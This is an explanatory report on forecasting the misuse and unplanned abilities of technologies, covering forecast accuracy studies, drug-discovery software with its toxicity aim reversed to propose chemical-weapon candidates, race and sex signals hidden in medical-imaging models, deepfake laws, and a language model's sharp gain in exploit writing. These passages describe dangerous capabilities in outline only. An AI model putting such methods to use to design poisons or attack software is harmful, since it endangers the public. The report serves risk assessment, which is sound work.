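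Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter test to forecasts that gave a year for an event. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within a set margin of the stated year, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020, for example, could be up to six years early or late. About 38% or 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked 11 or more years ahead did, even though the test allowed longer forecasts a larger error in years.

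Fye and colleagues also found that statistical and other quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall, but that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. For a scan, this suggests asking the panel what might happen and using measured trends, where they exist, to estimate the date.

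Kott and Perconti obtained much higher scores. They extracted 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources, including a novel and a magazine article, and ten senior US Army scientists judged them. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The scientists could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts, or 81%, were at least half true. Kott and Perconti then counted every forecast that pointed to a field where research had made significant progress and was still active, which raised the figure to 89%. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, summarises the accuracy as "76% or better" and recommends such forecasts for managing NATO's research.

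### Why the scores run from 14% to 89%

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, 11 or more years ahead | The event happened close to the stated year | 14% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Albright, 100 innovations by 2000 | Judges' average rating was at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti, 81 military technologies by 2020 | Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
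| Kott and Perconti, the same 81 | At least half true | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti, the same 81 | Research had advanced and was still active | 89% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a robot scout vehicle would appear in 2020, and one went on sale in 2010. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, because the vehicle came ten years early and they would allow an error of only seven and a half years. Kott and Perconti would count it as entirely true, because they required only that the technology exist by 2020. If the vehicle were instead still in the laboratory in 2020 but making good progress, the forecast would fail both tests and pass only the loosest one, which produced the 89% figure.

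That last test is too easy, because an army decides which research to fund partly by reading forecasts, so a prediction can keep a field active whether or not it produces a weapon. The 76% is more informative, and it may be slightly low, since Kott and Perconti published it two years before the deadline. They also removed the original writers' qualifications, changing "X may be possible if research succeeds" to "X will be available", which made some forecasts harder to satisfy than the writers intended.

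The definition of success explains only part of the gap, because the forecasts were different too. Kott and Perconti set aside publications with little technical detail and statements too vague to judge. Some of the remaining forecasts were fairly safe. One, from 2000, was that a tank would fire a laser-guided munition, when air forces had already been dropping laser-guided bombs for about thirty years. Muehlhauser similarly complains that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation on the 1967 list seemed, so we can't tell how many of the correct forecasts were obvious.

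Kott and Perconti cite a second long-range study, in which researchers in 1981 made 18 predictions about mental health care in 2011. Nine were that something would happen, and nine that something would not. Thirteen of the 18 (72%) were right. As a baseline, coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more right about one time in twenty. The result is some evidence of skill, though much weaker than "72% correct" suggests.

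All three groups of researchers found that forecasts about computing did better than most. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, against less than half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's data, average accuracy was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to trends already steady in 1967, when computing power was rising and its cost was falling, which forecasters could extend.

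This is encouraging for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of what people will do with them. Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology was ready, not whether anyone used it in war, because use depends on politics as well as engineering. Under their rules, a forecaster in 2012 could have earned full marks for predicting small, cheap, camera-carrying drones without foreseeing that an armed group would attach explosives to them.

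### What the lists leave out

Most of these scores show how many items on a list made in advance came true, but very little about important developments that were never on the list. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this limitation. They did not count technologies that appeared without a forecast, although they consider missing one as serious as making a false prediction. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a discovery like tabun could not have affected their score.

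To count what a scan missed, a researcher needs an independent list of developments that turned out to matter. Health services have something close to this, because they carry out full assessments of some technologies. Spain's national scan identified 338 emerging technologies other than drugs from 2016 to 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the full assessments. In a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, 31% of the technologies had a full assessment, and the scan had identified all of those three years beforehand. But Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues don't report the share of all full assessments whose subject the scan had found first, which would have shown how much the scan missed.

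Singapore's horizon scan identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and examined 20 of them in depth. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, found that 14 of the 20 belonged to the top ten trends named by Canada's health technology agency. But those 14 were in only five fields, so about half of the Canadian trends seem to have had no matching assessment in Singapore. The other 1,683 technologies may have covered some of those trends. Agreement between two agencies is weak evidence of accuracy, because both may read the same journals and miss the same things.

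Neither comparison would catch many unplanned uses, because both scans look for new technologies and new uses often involve old ones. By 1957 Marsilid had been on the market for years, so there would have been no reason to include it in a scan for emerging drugs.

The drug study by Andriani and colleagues comes closest to counting the unplanned uses that a scan would miss. In that study, a literature search at each drug's launch would have missed roughly nine out of ten distant uses. A scan might have found more by asking doctors directly or by repeating the search every few years, but the study tested neither method.

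More scoring rounds would not help much to identify a use that nobody has proposed. Wright argues in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that every existing forecasting method, including expert judgement, statistics, the Delphi method and prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), has fundamental weaknesses when an event is rare and its impact is high.

Some practitioners would object to scoring horizon scans for accuracy. The Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025) drew on interviews with 21 outside organisations, many of which stressed that their work is not about predicting the future. They imagine several possible futures to prepare for each and react faster when one begins to happen. The evaluators examined the Bank's structures and processes and chose not to judge individual analyses.

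The objection is reasonable for scenarios, which can be useful even if none of them happens, but less convincing for a list of priorities. A panel that lists 15 issues and leaves out 60 has judged which deserve attention, and it can be wrong. If nobody checks, an organisation may spend years on a method that performs no better than picking issues at random. *Scanning the horizon* (2019), a systematic review of methods, called for more research into which work best.

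Poor record-keeping makes it harder to check a scan's accuracy. According to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, there is still no standard for reporting how a scan identified, selected and ranked health technologies. Without a record of the rejected items, nobody can later calculate sensitivity or specificity, even for the issues the panel considered. Keeping such records is feasible. Antarctic researchers published all of the roughly 1,000 questions they received for a scan of research priorities, from which 75 scientists chose 80.

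### New uses of existing technology

Military planners have thought more than most about new uses of old equipment, but they have not measured how well they predict them. *Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the US Army, describes how Ukrainians turned drones into weapons by strapping or welding small arms and explosives to them. The committee notes that this depended on materials, controls and communications that other people had developed separately, long before anyone needed them for the war. A scan of only one of those components would have been unlikely to reveal the weapon.

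Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told the committee that surprise usually comes from when and how someone deploys a technology, and seldom from the technology itself. His remark appears in the National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), another chapter of the study. It fits his results with Perconti, in which forecasters did well at predicting which technologies would exist but were not scored on how people would use them. Kott thinks the Army can anticipate surprise through disciplined brainstorming, if it brainstorms regularly and records its forecasts.

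The committee found little sign that the Army was connecting such thinking to its research. One programme, Focused Excursions, brings scientists and soldiers together every quarter to explore what might be possible by 2040. Senior commanders and a central planning office supply the questions, and only Army personnel may take part. The committee thought the programme lacked people who could suggest imaginative applications of new science. Another programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, works in public with universities, companies and think tanks, but it has no established way to turn its ideas into projects. The committee proposed a shared system for collecting ideas from soldiers, contractors and researchers, which would at least reach the people who use the equipment.

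Even a correct forecast may go unused. During the Second World War, German scientists knew that strips of metal dropped from aircraft could confuse radar, and they had tested something similar. Germany stopped the work because it feared the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. The British developed the strips anyway and used them against German radar. The National Academies committee concluded that nobody can eliminate technological surprise, but that measures that help prevent it also reduce its effects. It recommended that the Army rehearse its response to a surprise, as it already does with other operations.

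Focused Excursions is also limited as a way of finding harmful uses because it starts with commanders' questions, which concern the Army's own problems. Among IKEA customers, starting with a problem worked better than starting with a product for producing exaptive uses. But to anticipate what an enemy might do with a hobby drone, participants would have to start with what the enemy wants and cannot easily get.

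## Experiments with specialised AI systems

The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a meeting every two years on scientific developments that could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers started from what an enemy might want and invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company responded with an experiment on its own software.

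### A drug-discovery system with its aim reversed

Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the opening of a 2022 article in which he, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi described the experiment. The company's software designs new molecules and scores them, normally rewarding a predicted effect on a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it rated as more toxic.

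The reversal worked because a system can avoid toxic molecules only if it can estimate how toxic each one is, and the same estimates can guide a search toward toxic molecules. Deleting the estimates would remove the danger, but it would also make the system worse at designing safe drugs.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. Such predictions tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike any already tested. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the scores reflect real toxicity, but they don't show what share of the other molecules would be poisonous. Producing the list took six hours, but making a weapon would take much more work.

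According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the results and decided not to narrow the list or test anything. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, replied that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought producing so many hazardous candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

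This disagreement is mostly about use and harm. On capability, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not show that the molecules were toxic. That seems right, and the evidence is unlikely to become much stronger, because someone would have to make and test suspected poisons. Public evidence for dangerous capabilities of this kind will often be limited to predictions.

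The four researchers wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", even though their company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins and had published models for predicting toxicity. This looks like functional fixedness, since they had always treated the toxicity estimate as a safety feature. The conference organisers presumably suspected something already, since they asked. So other people had probably thought of the dangerous use before the developers did, and one question from outside the company was enough to reveal it to them. It's hard to say how often such questions reveal a danger, because nobody has counted the ones that led to nothing.

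Publishing the result also had drawbacks, because a journal article reaches potential attackers as well as officials, whereas the German decree of 1935 sent reports of dangerous discoveries to a single army. According to Ekins's slides, the Spiez Laboratory approved the article before submission, and the editor and reviewers removed details even after the authors had cut some. The work led to a White House briefing and a telephone call from the FBI, but Ekins now asks whether the work should have been done at all.

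### Sex and age in photographs of the eye

Researchers have also found an unplanned ability in systems trained on medical images. A Google team trained neural networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Clinics had taken most of these photographs to screen people for diabetic eye disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan et al., 2017) reports that the networks could estimate a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average. Always guessing the average age would have given an error of 7.06 years.

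The networks were also very good at telling men from women, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For smoking the AUC was only 0.71, and estimates of body mass index were barely better than always guessing the average.

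Poplin and colleagues trained the networks specifically to make these predictions, so they showed that the photographs contained the information, but not that any existing system for detecting eye disease could already extract it. However, they used the same training procedure that researchers had used to detect diabetic eye disease. Anyone with such a procedure and a record of each patient's sex could have trained a network to predict sex just by changing the labels.

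Later studies support the basic finding. In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) trained standard networks on photographs from a study of 48,460 adults. The networks estimated age to within 2.96 years and identified sex correctly 84% of the time. The 84% is the share of correct answers, so it cannot be compared directly with Poplin and colleagues' 0.97, which is an AUC.

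In 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reported success at predicting sex from retinal images with far fewer training images than the nearly 1.8 million used for the original result. The researchers took networks that already had some skill with images and trained them further. They also cite evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task. What the networks detect is still unclear. Poplin and colleagues found that their network relied mainly on the area where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, describes the specific features as elusive.

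### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a social category only loosely related to ancestry, from medical images. Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could identify a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

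They then looked for an ordinary explanation. If Black and White patients differed in weight or illness, for example, a network might be detecting that difference. But predictions from such information alone were much less accurate:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
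| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

A network could also predict race well after the researchers had filtered out so much of the images that the radiologists among them could not tell they were X-rays. Covering any one-ninth of the image made little difference. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible. One result suggests that disease plays some part, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, but a smaller training set might also explain that drop.

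Other researchers suspect that networks predict race from differences in how hospitals take the images. *RadDiff* (2026) used software that describes in words how two sets of images differ, and attributed race prediction largely to non-biological causes. Its evidence is indirect, because a network may not rely on the visible differences between two groups of X-rays. In 2022, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a similar conclusion about ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks could predict age and sex at several institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions.

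The explanation matters because hospitals could remove much of the signal by standardising their equipment if it comes from camera settings, but not if it is spread through the anatomy.

### What a disease detector contains

Like Poplin and colleagues, Gichoya and colleagues mostly trained networks for the very ability they were studying. The preprint of their paper, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, also describes a test on a network built for another task. It had three steps:

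1. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays.
2. They removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a diagnosis, and froze the rest.
3. They added a new final layer and trained only that layer to predict race.

The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that networks trained to detect disease are likely to learn cues about race and use them in their decisions.

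Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that the test cannot support this conclusion. They repeated it on several networks, including one that had learned only from ordinary photographs and one with random settings that had learned nothing. On one large collection of chest X-rays, they obtained these AUCs for race:

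| What the network had learned before receiving a new final layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| To detect disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To recognise objects in ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned about race from medical data. Its general ability to recognise shapes and textures still allowed a new final layer to predict race almost as well as one added to a disease detector. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a medical one with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". It would give a positive result for a disease detector that uses race in its diagnoses, but it might also give one for a detector that does not.

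Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted race much better than any of the disease detectors with new final layers, by about 0.17 in AUC. If the disease detectors had learned to recognise race strongly during their own training, the gap should have been smaller. They found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, although they could not rule out a weak effect. Some differences in performance remained after they corrected for age and illness. In particular, the detectors were worse at finding fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

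More careful training seems to reduce how much information about race a disease detector contains. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, used only X-rays taken from the front or back and made random changes to the images during training, which earlier research had found helpful. With a new final layer, their detector predicted race with an AUC of 0.64 on data from the same hospital and 0.62 on data from another. These figures are well below those in *Reading Race*, but the two tests used different patients and racial groups, so better training may not explain the whole difference.

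Sutariya and Petersen then cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs. On data from the other hospital, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced the AUC for race to 0.57, but diagnosis got noticeably worse. Gichoya and colleagues had expected technical fixes to fail. The small improvement from cropping suggests they were a little too pessimistic, though cropping made no difference at the hospital that supplied the training data.

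### Shortcuts based on age and sex

A model can contain information about patients, such as their age and sex, without using it to detect disease. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) looked for evidence that six image models use this information, testing them on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Sharma trained a simple program to predict disease from each model's internal description of an image, then removed the parts of the description that corresponded to age and sex and trained the program again. The predictions got worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease data, with AUC falling by up to 0.09.

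That loss has two possible explanations. The program may have been using age as a shortcut, by treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Or the disease and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing signs of age also removes real signs of disease. To test which was right, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither age nor sex could help predict who was ill. (One small dataset had too few patients to match on sex as well as age.) In these pairs, removing the information no longer caused a loss bigger than 0.005, about the smallest the test could detect. Sharma concludes that the original losses came from shortcuts.

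This kind of shortcut could lead to a healthy older person being falsely diagnosed with glaucoma. It would be easy to miss in the dataset with the largest losses, because the healthy people there were younger than the patients, so the shortcut improved the score. But Sharma tested simple programs built on top of the models, not products in clinical use. The result shows a risk that developers should check for, but does not establish that patients have been harmed.

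*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) offers some evidence of a similar problem in software that outlines the heart in MRI scans. The software's internal description of a scan revealed the patient's race, and the researchers consider this a likely cause of its unequal accuracy across races. Most of the racial signal came from outside the heart, for example fat under the skin.

The phonograph and the hobby drone led to harm or benefit only after people chose a new use for them. These cases differ because a hospital could use an X-ray program exactly as its makers intended and still harm patients, through an ability that nobody wanted or knew about. Someone who watched only for new uses would miss that ability.

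Published results may overstate how often medical AI can identify a patient's race, because researchers have more reason to publicise a surprising ability than its absence. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier system for judging arthritis from knee X-rays that could not identify race. Gichoya and colleagues cite another study, of 1,296 chest X-rays, in which the AUC for identifying race was 0.66. Estimating a base rate from these experiments would require a count of all attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

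### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and researchers use them to propose new proteins or genomes. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, from June 2026, gives several reasons to expect dangerous abilities in them. The models have helped produce working proteins that do not exist in nature, and new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They can also increasingly predict results that once required trial and error in the laboratory.

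Of these, the bacteriophage work comes closest to testing a dangerous ability experimentally. It showed that the approach can work for one kind of virus, and it raised concern that someone might apply similar methods to small viruses capable of causing a pandemic. That concern is an inference. Using a harmless virus that infects bacteria makes the research safer, but it leaves open the more important question of whether the same methods would work for a virus that infects people.

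*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives another example, involving proteins that attach to one another. A model that can design an antibody to attach to a flu virus might also help someone make a virus attach better to human cells. The model would be doing the same thing for someone with a different purpose. This case is closer to the hobby drone than to Marsilid, because a forecaster could list it just by asking who else might want what the model already does.

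None of these examples shows that a model gave anyone practical help in causing harm. Testing that would require comparing people who use the model with people who use existing methods, on a harmless task similar enough to the dangerous one for the result to carry over. Publishing a positive result would tell potential attackers which tool to use, so researchers may keep some findings private, as the drug-discovery team did with the details of its method. A lack of published results is therefore weak evidence of safety.

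### Three routes to an unplanned ability

The experiments suggest three ways a specialised system can gain an ability its developers did not plan. Some would be easier than others to check for in a horizon scan before release.

| Route | Example | Check before release | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing an aim | Drug software that rewards toxicity | List everything the system avoids, and ask what would happen if it sought that instead | Whether the results would work in practice |
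| Information hidden in the data | Sex in photographs of the retina | Test for age, sex, race and other known characteristics | Anything nobody thought of or recorded |
| Skill carried over from a related task | Race prediction by a network trained on ordinary photographs | Give the system a little training on related tasks | Tasks nobody tried, or more training than the testers gave |

A system may gain a capability by more than one route. Chest X-rays contain information about race, but only a capable enough network can extract it. Glocker and colleagues showed that a network can gain the skill to do this from training on ordinary photographs.

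Reversing an aim is the easiest change to check because it requires only a description of the system. A reviewer who read that the drug software penalised toxicity could have asked what would happen if it rewarded toxicity. The answer would justify a closer look, though it would not show how dangerous the software was. The reviewer would also need to know who can change the aim. Someone with a copy of the code may be able to, while a customer who can only send requests through a website may not. Urbina and colleagues suggested controlling access in this way and vetting users, but they also noted that their software was similar to freely available programs, which limits the benefit of restricting one company's copy.

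Checking for hidden information takes more work, because testers need images from patients whose characteristics they know. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend recording self-reported race in medical datasets, and they noted in 2022 that regulators had no strong process for finding such abilities. Racial discrimination in medicine was already a familiar harm, so a tester could have decided to test for race long before anyone knew that X-rays revealed it. Starting from known harms, which also helps with lists of uses, would not have helped with a characteristic that no hospital recorded.

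Software can now do part of this job. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for finding unwanted information in a model's internal descriptions of images, though the user has to say which characteristics to look for. On artificial data that contained no hidden information, three of the methods raised a false alarm every time (a specificity of zero). Cajas and colleagues also tested ten other methods on chest X-ray models, and between two and five of them detected the patient's sex, depending on the model and the data. They recommend relying on agreement between methods, which prevented false alarms in the artificial data.

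A positive result is still hard to interpret without a comparison. If a disease detector reveals patients' race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78, but a network trained on ordinary photographs does about as well, the disease training may have added nothing. The X-rays still reveal race, however, and someone could use either network to sort patients by it.

Skill carried over from a related task is the hardest to check, because the list of related tasks has no natural end. Some transfers are predictable, such as the use of protein-structure models to find places where a drug might attach. In a scan, testers could choose a few tasks that would matter most to someone with a harmful aim and measure how well the system learns them from a small amount of extra data. Showing that the system can't do a task on the day of release is not enough. The networks that learned to predict sex from a small set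 of retinal photographs could not have done so before the extra training, and a user may have more data and patience than the testers.

Any of these checks can also go out of date when somebody modifies the system. Sharma gave one of the retinal models further training on a small set of glaucoma images. The model's overall accuracy at detecting glaucoma stayed the same, but the link between its glaucoma scores and the age of healthy people nearly doubled. A developer who repeated only the accuracy test would have missed this change.

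## What happened after AI systems were released

For two kinds of AI system, the public record after release is detailed enough to show what people knew and when they acted. The first is image software, which people used to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The second is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved much better than its predecessors at attacking computer systems. Its developer, Anthropic, says this ability was a by-product of other improvements, while an outside researcher suspects that the company trained the model for it.

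### From a Reddit forum to a European ban

On 2 November 2017 somebody opened a forum on the discussion site Reddit for pornographic videos in which AI had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University writes that the forum soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made their own videos. The videos became known as deepfakes, the username of the man who had first posted them.

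The first detailed press report, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), appeared less than six weeks later. It described the man as a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher. He worked with free tools that companies such as Google had released for general use. He compared his method to one that researchers at the chip company Nvidia had developed, which could turn a video of a summer scene into a winter one. The Nvidia researchers declined to comment on this application. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole that such fakes had once required visual-effects professionals and a lot of money, and that everyone needed to know how easy they had become.

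Deepfakes soon became even easier to make. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, deepfake forum users had produced a simple app by mid-January 2018, about eleven weeks after the first forum opened.

Cole doesn't mention anyone who had predicted this, but somebody may well have, because the demand was old. Cole notes that people had been making fake nude photographs of celebrities with ordinary editing software for years, and that the pictures had a devoted following. A forecaster in 2016 could have started from that demand and asked what would make the pictures easier to produce. The case resembles the hobby drone, since the technology did roughly what its developers intended, but for people they hadn't had in mind. It is not a clean example of exaptation, though, because the programmer wrote the face-swapping program itself for pornography, although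 he used a general method and general tools.

The European Union's ban on the tools came much later:

| Date | Event | Time since the forum opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | The Reddit forum opens | |
| 11 December 2017 | Cole's article appears | Under 6 weeks |
| Mid-January 2018 | Users have a simple app | About 11 weeks |
| July 2021 | A study for the European Parliament suggests that lawmakers could ban this use | 3 years 8 months |
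| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force without such a ban | 6 years 9 months |
| March 2026 | Members of the European Parliament propose a ban on the tools | 8 years 4 months |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply | 9 years 1 month |

In *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) found that sexual deepfakes seemed to target women almost exclusively. They also pointed out a gap in the draft AI Act, which required labels on deepfakes but did not class them as high-risk and left it unclear whether any were prohibited. In a summary with the same title, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) adds that labels might not be enough for non-consensual pornography. That seems obvious, since a label tells viewers that a video is fake but does little for the woman in it. The Service suggests prohibiting certain uses, and says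 that some jurisdictions, including the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, had already done so.

Five years later, a European Commission review settled the uncertainty about the Act by finding that its existing prohibitions did not cover systems that generate such images, according to a Portuguese government page, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*.

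Better forecasting would have done little to shorten the delay, because by 2021 the misuse was public and experts had already described the gap in the law and listed a ban among the remedies. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) says that the agreement followed worldwide outrage over images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The ban came into effect only about nine months after members of the European Parliament proposed it. This suggests that the scandal influenced lawmakers more than the study had, although the study may have helped them act quickly.

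The nine-year figure also depends on which law one counts. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that earlier EU rules, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly addressed how the images spread. The Next Web (2024) describes an EU directive that makes it a crime to create and share them, but gives member states until 14 June 2027 to adopt it into national law. The gap could therefore reach nine years and seven months in some countries, though it was under four years in those that had acted by July 2021.

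### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also prohibits any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A ban on specialised apps alone would not have covered Grok, the product behind the scandal, because it is a general-purpose chatbot.

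The regulation still allows providers to develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. It restricts purposes and foreseeable uses but not the capability, so in effect it requires providers to forecast misuse. That was fairly easy for this use, which had nine years of public history by the time the ban applied. The foreseeability test would be much harder to apply to a use that nobody had yet recorded, because a provider could plausibly say that it was not foreseeable.

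Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited sites offering to undress people in photographs were accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid using a real person's picture, the reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated one. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. No real person had refused consent, a weakness the reporters recognise, so the test cannot show what the sites would do with a photograph of someone who had. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) says that the one inaccessible site was governed by Estonian law.

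A count on the first day is weak evidence of whether the ban will work. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

### A jump in cyber ability, and two explanations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and software developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic staff Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. In one test, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview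 did so 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision, and say that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, the skill carried over from related tasks, which is one of the three ways specialised systems can also gain unplanned abilities.

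Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested a different cause. He thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a company had seriously trained on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Cyber tasks suit this method because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can usually check whether an attempt worked. Anthropic also had experience testing its models' cyber skills, so it could have turned those tests into training tasks fairly easily. His main evidence is that scores rose hugely on cyber tasks, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. He calls all of this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

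Anthropic, unlike Millidge, knows what it trained the model on, which is a good reason to give its account more weight. But the two explanations may be closer than they sound, because training in ordinary programming may include finding and repairing security flaws. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "explicitly" training the model in cyber skills.

An outsider could settle the matter most directly by inspecting the list of training tasks. If cyber tasks were absent or rare, Millidge would be wrong. If they were common, someone would still need to measure how much they contributed, for example by training two copies of a smaller model, one with the cyber tasks and one without. Scores from successive stages of training would also help. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks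 AI progress, provides some early evidence of this kind. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the version released in April was much better, so a good part of the gain probably came late in training. This would be expected under Millidge's explanation, but also under Anthropic's if the late stage consisted of general coding practice.

Another approach is to compare the jump in cyber ability with the jump in other abilities, which should be similar in size if general improvement was the cause. Epoch AI puts cyber ability about seven months ahead of its previous trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that the model's general ability advanced by at least six months' normal progress in two months, putting it at least four months ahead of schedule. Four months is less than seven, as Millidge would expect. But the 90% confidence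 interval for the cyber figure runs from 3 to 13 months, and the two estimates use different baselines, so the comparison doesn't favour either side by much.

Millidge also predicts that developers of freely available models could reach similar cyber ability within about a year by training for it directly. If they do, it will show that direct training is enough to produce the ability, but not that Anthropic used it. The spread of the ability would not count against Anthropic either, because its own staff expect it. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

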